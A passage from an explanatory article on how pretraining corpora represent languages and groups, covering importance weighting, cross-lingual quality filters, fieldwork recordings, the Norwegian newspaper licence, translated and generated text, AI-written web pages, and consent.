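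Weights matter when a model has to make some mistakes, because they determine which mistakes are penalised most. A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, so the weights have no mistakes left to trade off. The weights' effect also faded in BERT, a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took more than 100 passes through the data, where three or four are usual. L2 regularization, a common technique that penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect that weights in the loss did not undo.

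Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later work in which weights still affect how well a network generalises if training stops after a finite number of steps. It also covers work on replacements for ordinary weights.

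These experiments used classifiers, and weights probably keep more of their effect in pretraining. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, no model can predict both continuations with certainty, so their relative weight still matters. Pretraining also goes through most text only once or a few times. The weights are most likely to lose their effect for a small language whose text a builder repeats dozens of times, since a large model may memorise individual pages. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their images, the network memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights still made little difference.

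### Filters fitted to each language

Quality classifiers were trained mostly on English, so builders who want to filter other languages must find good examples in each one or transfer the English standard. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on English examples and applied it to French, German and Chinese pages. The classifier used software that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. Models trained on the selected pages scored 2–4% higher.

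A classifier trained on other languages can even work better than one trained on the language being filtered. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) filtered French pages with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. A language model trained on those pages had a higher average score than one trained on pages selected by a French classifier. For Spanish, the average score was 38.6% with a classifier trained on many languages, 37.5% with a Spanish classifier and 36.4% without filtering.

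One possible explanation is that good writing has something in common across languages. Turki and colleagues concede that the classifier may instead respond to formatting, since its good examples were exam questions, encyclopedia text and chatbot conversations, which look alike in any language. Its bad examples were random web pages, which they assumed to be mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". If the classifier penalises informality, pooling languages spreads that penalty to people who write as they speak in any of those languages.

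Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether extending English quality filters to other languages harms a model's knowledge of other cultures. They machine-translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original pages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on data selected by the new FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 61.6% on a test of cultural knowledge, about the same as with the best existing multilingual filter (61.4%). When the classifier was trained only on English pages, the score was 59.3%. Including other languages seems to help, though this rests on one test at one model size. The test also asks about customs, which a model can know without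 knowing people's political opinions.

The same scoring scale can select different subjects in different languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) applied FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value to Romanian, and the filtered text improved a model's scores on three translated tests. Food and dining made up similar shares of the Romanian and English corpora before filtering. Filtering increased that share in Romanian but reduced it in English, and science ended up much scarcer in the filtered Romanian text than in the filtered English text. An audit of an English filter is therefore a poor guide to what the equivalent filter removes in another language.

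### Text without author labels

All of these methods work on units a builder can see, such as languages, websites and topics. A survey-style weight would instead divide a group's share of the target population by its share of the corpus's tokens. A census gives population shares by age, sex, region and often occupation, but nobody knows the token shares for most web text, because pages rarely identify their authors. Al Ghussin and colleagues' region labels and Lucy and colleagues' self-descriptions fill only part of this gap.

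Builders could try to infer a writer's group from the text, but a classifier picks out the group's most stereotypical writing. In Deas and colleagues' audit, for example, lists of rappers' names scored as African American Language. Suppose a group wrote 200 of 10,000 pages. A classifier flags the 60 most stereotypical of those pages and mistakenly flags 98 pages by other people. The builder then repeats every flagged page ten times.

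| Pages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| By the group, flagged | 60 | 600 |
| By the group, not flagged | 140 | 140 |
| By others, flagged by mistake | 98 | 980 |
| By others, not flagged | 9,702 | 9,702 |

The group's share of the corpus rises from 2% to 6.5%, but stereotypical pages now make up 81% of what the group contributes, up from 30%. The imitations outnumber everything the group wrote, and members who write in a standard style have lost influence within their own group. A more accurate classifier would reduce the mistakes, but it would have to infer people's ethnicity or class without asking them.

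### What more weight can and cannot repair

Reweighting and new filters can correct a skew only among texts that the builder has.

| Problem | What can reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A language has too small a share of training | Temperature sampling, UniMax | Differences between the people who write in it and its other speakers |
| A filter discards a trade or dialect | Other reference text, a looser cut-off | Pages that no crawler fetched |
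| A group's few pages come from unusual members | Weights within the group, if labels exist | Any kind of member who wrote nothing |
| A group has no text in the corpus | Nothing | The whole gap |

Repairing a filter also requires the pages it removed. Someone who starts from FineWeb-Edu cannot restore a home inspector's page by changing weights, and has to return to FineWeb or Common Crawl. The conditions that make survey weighting work do not hold for the problems in the last two rows.

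Uyghur shows how giving a language more weight could affect the viewpoints a model learns. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 10.4% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. If temperature sampling raises Uyghur's share of training twentyfold, it raises those outlets' share twentyfold too. The model would write better Uyghur but may also absorb more of the government's positions. A benchmark of grammar or reading comprehension would measure only the improvement in language skill.

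These trials of mixtures and filters measured loss, perplexity and accuracy, but none measured viewpoints. The closest they came to opinion was cultural knowledge. According to Ceron and colleagues, most research on political opinions in language models has examined the models' answers or later stages of training. Their own study correlated corpora with answers but did not change the mixture. Waight and colleagues did change a model's training text, but they did so to test how scripted news affects its answers, not to correct a skew.

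A direct test would train two models on the same collection, one with its natural proportions and one with a corrected mixture. Before any post-training or calibration, it would compare both base models' answers with those of randomly sampled survey respondents, including people who are offline. If the corrected model came closer to the online respondents but no closer to the offline ones, its average improvement would have come from people the corpus already covered.

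## Collecting, licensing or generating the missing text

Reweighting cannot help people who have no text in the corpus, so a builder who wants to include them has to add text. The builder can record and transcribe speech, license an archive that crawlers cannot reach, translate text from a language that has more of it, or generate text with a language model. Translation and generation produce far more text for the money, but most of the opinions in that text come from people outside the missing group.

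### Recording languages that people rarely write

Rashid (2026), in *Oral to Web*, describes a government project to document 42 minority languages and dialects of Bangladesh, many of which have little or no written tradition. Fieldworkers used the same template with speakers of each one: 475 words, 887 sentences and 862 prompts for longer speech. They collected a median of 420 words per language. The corpus has 85,792 entries, about 2,000 per language, and 107 hours of transcribed audio.

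The speakers chose their own wording but rarely the content. Fieldworkers presented a Bengali word or sentence and asked for the equivalent. Even the longer speech followed set scenarios, such as a conversation about lost cattle or a shortage of drinking water, so a villager with strong opinions about who should get the water had little chance to express them. The entries record the speech in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for sounds that hardly anyone uses for everyday writing.

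This design suits the project's main purpose, because having the same items in every language lets linguists compare how each one forms a question or a past tense. Some of the recordings may also be the last ever made of their languages. Rengmitcha, for example, has about six remaining speakers, all over 60, and the project recorded 125 minutes of it.

The corpus is tiny for pretraining. At 150 words a minute, 107 hours of speech contain at most about a million words, or 24,000 per language, which is about 48,000 tokens if each word takes two. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained their Apertus models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. An equal split of that 40% would give each language 3.3 billion tokens, nearly 70,000 times as much. The Bangladesh project spent an average of 3.3 days collecting speech in each language, and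 at that pace one team would need almost 190 years to collect a billion tokens.

A few thousand examples are more useful after pretraining than during it. Developers in a Norwegian project used fewer than 5,000 examples to teach models to follow instructions, so a few weeks of fieldwork could supply a comparable set. Evaluation may need even fewer. The survey simulations showed that about 100 real answers can correct a model's estimate of opinion if they come from a suitable sample. The Bangladesh corpus cannot be used this way because it has a median of four speakers per language, and they were not asked for their opinions.

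Fieldwork can also help developers build speech recognition, which could then transcribe recordings that people made for their own reasons. A local radio station with ten hours of talk a day broadcasts about 33 million words a year, including complaints that callers chose to raise. But Rashid cites research in which recognition gets much worse with less than ten hours of transcribed audio, and no language in the Bangladesh corpus has more than six hours.

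### Opening an archive

A licence can add billions of words at once if somebody has already digitised them. The National Library of Norway holds digital copies of almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models with and without this material to measure its effect on performance (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024).

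The smaller of two training datasets had 40 billion words from the web, government reports and works in the public domain. The larger one added books and newspapers that publishers control, for a total of 82 billion words. The models trained on the same number of tokens, so training made about two passes over the larger dataset and about three over the smaller one. On 28 Norwegian tasks, adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance, while adding fiction seemed to lower it.

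The tasks tested skills such as summarising, translating and answering quiz questions. A builder who followed the results might leave out novels, although novels can record how a family argues about money in a way newspapers rarely do. One set of tasks tested for bias against particular groups, but no task compared the models' opinions with those of Norwegians.

In December 2025 the library signed a newspaper licence that Kopinor, which represented the rightsholders, calls the first of its kind internationally. It covers articles more than a year old and excludes magazines and the trade press. The text comes from journalists and the people they chose to quote, so it improves coverage of local events and institutions more than coverage of people whom reporters seldom interview. Older newspapers also contain the opinions of many people who have since died. That is useful for a model of Norwegian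 history, but could mislead a researcher who wants to know what Norwegians think today.

The library intends the licensed text for models in Norwegian and Sami, the language of an Indigenous people in the far north. It launched new models in its Borealis series in August 2026. The series includes models for Sami, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026).

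### Translating from a richer language

Machine translation can turn English text into almost any amount of text in a smaller language. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English web pages and Wikipedia articles into Indonesian and Tamil and trained small models on the results. They compared these with models trained on native text, which people had written in those languages. The table shows the accuracy of their largest Indonesian models (774 million parameters).

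| Pretraining text | Sentiment | Whether one sentence follows from another | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| 2.9 billion translated tokens | 62.6% | 61.6% | 45.2% |
| The same, then 1 billion native tokens | 63.7% | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| 4.3 billion native tokens | 63.7% | 56.6% | 54.7% |

On the first two tests, translated text worked about as well as native text or better. On toxic language, it gave less than a third of the improvement native text did, and adding a billion native tokens raised this to about half. Velasco and Roque conclude that tasks requiring cultural nuance need more native text. The formal English sources may also have contributed to the weaker result on toxic language, since half of the text came from FineWeb-Edu, which contains few insults.

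The Tamil results suggest that some benchmarks require little knowledge of how people write. The translation software scored 4.6 out of 100 for Tamil on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. BLEU tends to underrate translations into languages with many word endings, but 4.6 is still very low. Even so, the largest model trained on translated Tamil classified sentiment correctly 90.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the one trained on native Tamil.

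None of these tests measures opinions, though toxicity comes closest because it depends on what local readers find offensive. A translated corpus keeps the opinions of whoever wrote the original, as do the machine-translated pages already on the web. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its translated corpora, which keep the content of their sources and lack the cultural knowledge of people who speak the target language.

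Text from a place seems to help models with knowledge of its culture. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark with questions written from local sources, recommends native text over translations, partly because of an experiment with models developed for French. That experiment covered one language and a few smaller models, so it only weakly supports a general recommendation.

Translation does not always produce the right variety of a language either. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) used a large model to translate 5.5 million educational texts into Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The translations averaged 0.45 for Egyptian and 0.32 for Moroccan on a scale where 1 is fully dialectal. Many scientific terms have no common equivalent in the dialects, so the model kept them in the standard Arabic of schools and newspapers.

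### What generated text can add

A model can write a herder's complaint about grazing fees in seconds, but a theorem from information theory limits what anyone can learn from it. Let $V$ be the opinions of a missing group, $C$ the corpus, and $G$ the text generated by a model that learned only from $C$. Then

$$I(V;G)\le I(V;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is called the data-processing inequality. It means that generating text from a corpus cannot add information about the group beyond what the corpus contained.

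The earlier example of urban and rural opinion shows why. People online would have written the same text whether 20% or 50% of offline rural people held the view, so a model trained on that text would be identical in either case. If the builder asked it for imaginary diaries by offline villagers, those would be the same in either case too, however many the builder requested.

Generated text can add something new if it draws on outside information. El Mekki and colleagues took Egyptian and Moroccan respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and politics, and turned them into 1,200 short descriptions of people. They then asked the large model to write stories, essays, reviews and conversations from those people's points of view, using local news, proverbs and Wikipedia articles.

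This produced about 2.25 million texts, or nearly 1,900 for each description. Each person's answers therefore strongly influence the data, like a response given a very large weight in a survey. The survey might record that a woman distrusts the courts, but any reasons in the generated texts come from the model. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that the texts miss subtle cultural nuance, implicit knowledge, humour and sarcasm.

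They added the generated texts, the translations and 140,000 local web articles to a larger training mixture, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model further on it. The model's cultural knowledge score rose from 2.9 to 5.7 out of 10 for Egypt and from 2.3 to 5.9 for Morocco. Since the comparison was with the original model, it does not show how much each ingredient contributed. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 7.6 for Egypt without this training.

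The model's answers to survey questions also moved closer to those of Egyptians and Moroccans on most subjects. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the questions came from the same survey as the descriptions. The scoring also rewards a model for giving the majority answer, because its score on each question is the share of respondents who gave the same answer. If 60% of Egyptians say yes, a model that always answers yes scores 0.60, while one that answers yes 60% of the time scores 0.52 on average.

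Generating text works best for groups whose language a large model already writes well. El Mekki and colleagues warn that their method may fail for languages such as Berber because no available model writes them well enough. Their own model improved most over the first 10 billion training tokens, far more text than fieldwork could supply.

### Comparing costs

The available projects measure cost in different units, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

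| Method | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork in Bangladesh | 107 hours of speech in 40 languages | 16 collectors and 77 speakers over 90 days, then 10 linguists for four months |
| Norwegian newspaper licence | Access to an archive of roughly 9 billion words | 45 million kroner a year, or about $4–5 million |
| Translation and generation in *NileChat* | 5.5 million texts translated into two dialects, and 2.25 million generated texts | Four graphics processors for 1,096 hours |

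The Norwegian price comes to about 5 kroner a year per thousand words, if the licensed archive is the same size as the newspaper collection that de la Rosa and colleagues used. The work for *NileChat* took about 4,400 processor-hours, which would cost less than $10,000 to rent at $2 an hour. A builder with a limited budget and a token target will therefore choose translation or generation, even if a smaller amount of fieldwork would provide more information about what people think.

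### AI-written pages already on the web

Corpus builders also collect generated text unintentionally. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. In English-only pages it was 32.8%, and in pages with no English it was 17.0%. The 17.0% figure is less certain because the detection software caught only 36% of the AI texts in a multilingual test. The estimate corrects for missed pages but uses a single rate for all non-English languages, so the true figure for a small language could be very different.

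*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same software but reports a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages from July 2026. The study did not adjust for AI-written pages that the software missed, but adjusting at the rate the first study estimated for English would raise the figure only to about 14%. A stricter threshold probably explains more of the difference. Among pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, the software flagged about 1% in this study, compared with 4.5% of the English-only pages in the first.

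New pages are much more likely to be AI-written than old ones. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. But they note that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

A crawler that visited more little-known sites to find ordinary people's writing would also collect more AI text. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. Some of it still expresses the site owner's view, for example when a hairdresser asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, so filtering out every page with AI text would remove the views of people who find writing difficult.

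Pages written with AI also seem to be less varied. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new English pages each month from August 2022 to May 2025. The AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and on average they scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either less variety in writing style or more factual errors.

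Similarity in meaning is only a rough measure of agreement. If businesses use AI mostly for advertisements, AI pages will resemble one another because they cover the same subjects. The share of AI text and the similarity between pages could also have changed over time for separate reasons. However, experiments have also found less variety in text written by or with AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a study in which people who wrote with an AI assistant produced more similar essays. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that even the output of several models with varied prompts was less diverse than human comments.

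Suppose people who write about a subject are split 60–40, and 90% of model-written pages take the majority's side. If models write 24% of the pages, the majority view's share of the pages rises from 60% to 67%, even though no one's opinion has changed. A later model trained on those pages would start from the larger majority.

### Representation and consent

Some people are missing from a corpus because they refused to be included. Site opt-outs are the most visible example, but a family may also decline to be recorded, or a community may want to decide for itself who uses its language. Builders could still generate imitations of these groups' speech, but this would ignore the refusal. It also would not represent the groups' opinions, because the imitations contain no new information about them.

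There is a good case for trying to include people who are missing. A clinic or school may use a language model even if the training data contains nothing written by people like its patients or pupils, and the model will then describe them using what outsiders wrote. If the better-known members of a minority withdraw their writing, the model learns about the rest from fewer and perhaps less typical pages. The experiments with Chinese state media also suggest that official text may have more influence when a language has little independent writing.

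But people are not obliged to help a developer make its corpus accurate. Pollsters accept that some people will refuse to answer, and they report the response rate instead of making up the answers. Inclusion also carries risks. A model that understands a minority's language could help its speakers use public services, but it could also help the police search their messages. Speakers are usually better placed than a developer to judge which matters more. They may also object to a company profiting from stories they told to a linguist or a neighbour.

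The case for respecting refusals to provide training text seems stronger the more people have actually refused. Most missing people probably have not, because nobody has asked them. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, for example, very few of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list had blocked its crawler by name. Developers can ask more people for their text without overriding anyone's refusal. People who do not want their writing in a corpus may still agree to answer a survey, which would at least show where a model misrepresents them.

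Asking permission is more complicated when a language belongs to a whole community. The Bangladesh project held meetings in eight regions before it began, obtained informed consent from each speaker, and showed the finished data to members of each community. It then put everything on a government website without access restrictions. Rashid acknowledges that questions about community control and the right to withdraw data remain open, and people elsewhere may copy the recordings before the project answers them.

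It is also unclear who can consent on a community's behalf. The six remaining speakers of Rengmitcha could decide together. For a language with millions of speakers, any decision by a council or ministry will override some of them, either by including people who object or by excluding people who want to take part.

Norway's newspaper licence is meant to combine consent with representation. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), rightsholders can withdraw their works from future training at any time. They can also list individual articles for removal, for reasons such as privacy or defamation, and the library must act on the list every three months. The library agreed on the condition that the remaining works are representative "in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". If too many publishers withdraw, the library can renegotiate or end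 the agreement.

This condition covers the collection of newspapers but not whose opinions they contain. Only rightsholders can withdraw material, so a man whose divorce was reported in the local paper has to persuade the publisher to list the article for withdrawal. Once a government office approves Kopinor for the role, the agreement can also cover rightsholders who never joined an organisation that Kopinor represents, unless they object. Models that the library has already released stay in use even if the agreement ends.

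Still, the library keeps control of the text it collects. The agreement bars it from passing the corpus to third parties but lets it release the models it trains. It must also monitor how others use those models and act against anyone who breaks the licence. A language community could set up an archive on similar terms, keeping the recordings itself and deciding on each request to train a model. Most communities lack the money or computers to train models themselves, so they would probably need a library or university to do it for them.
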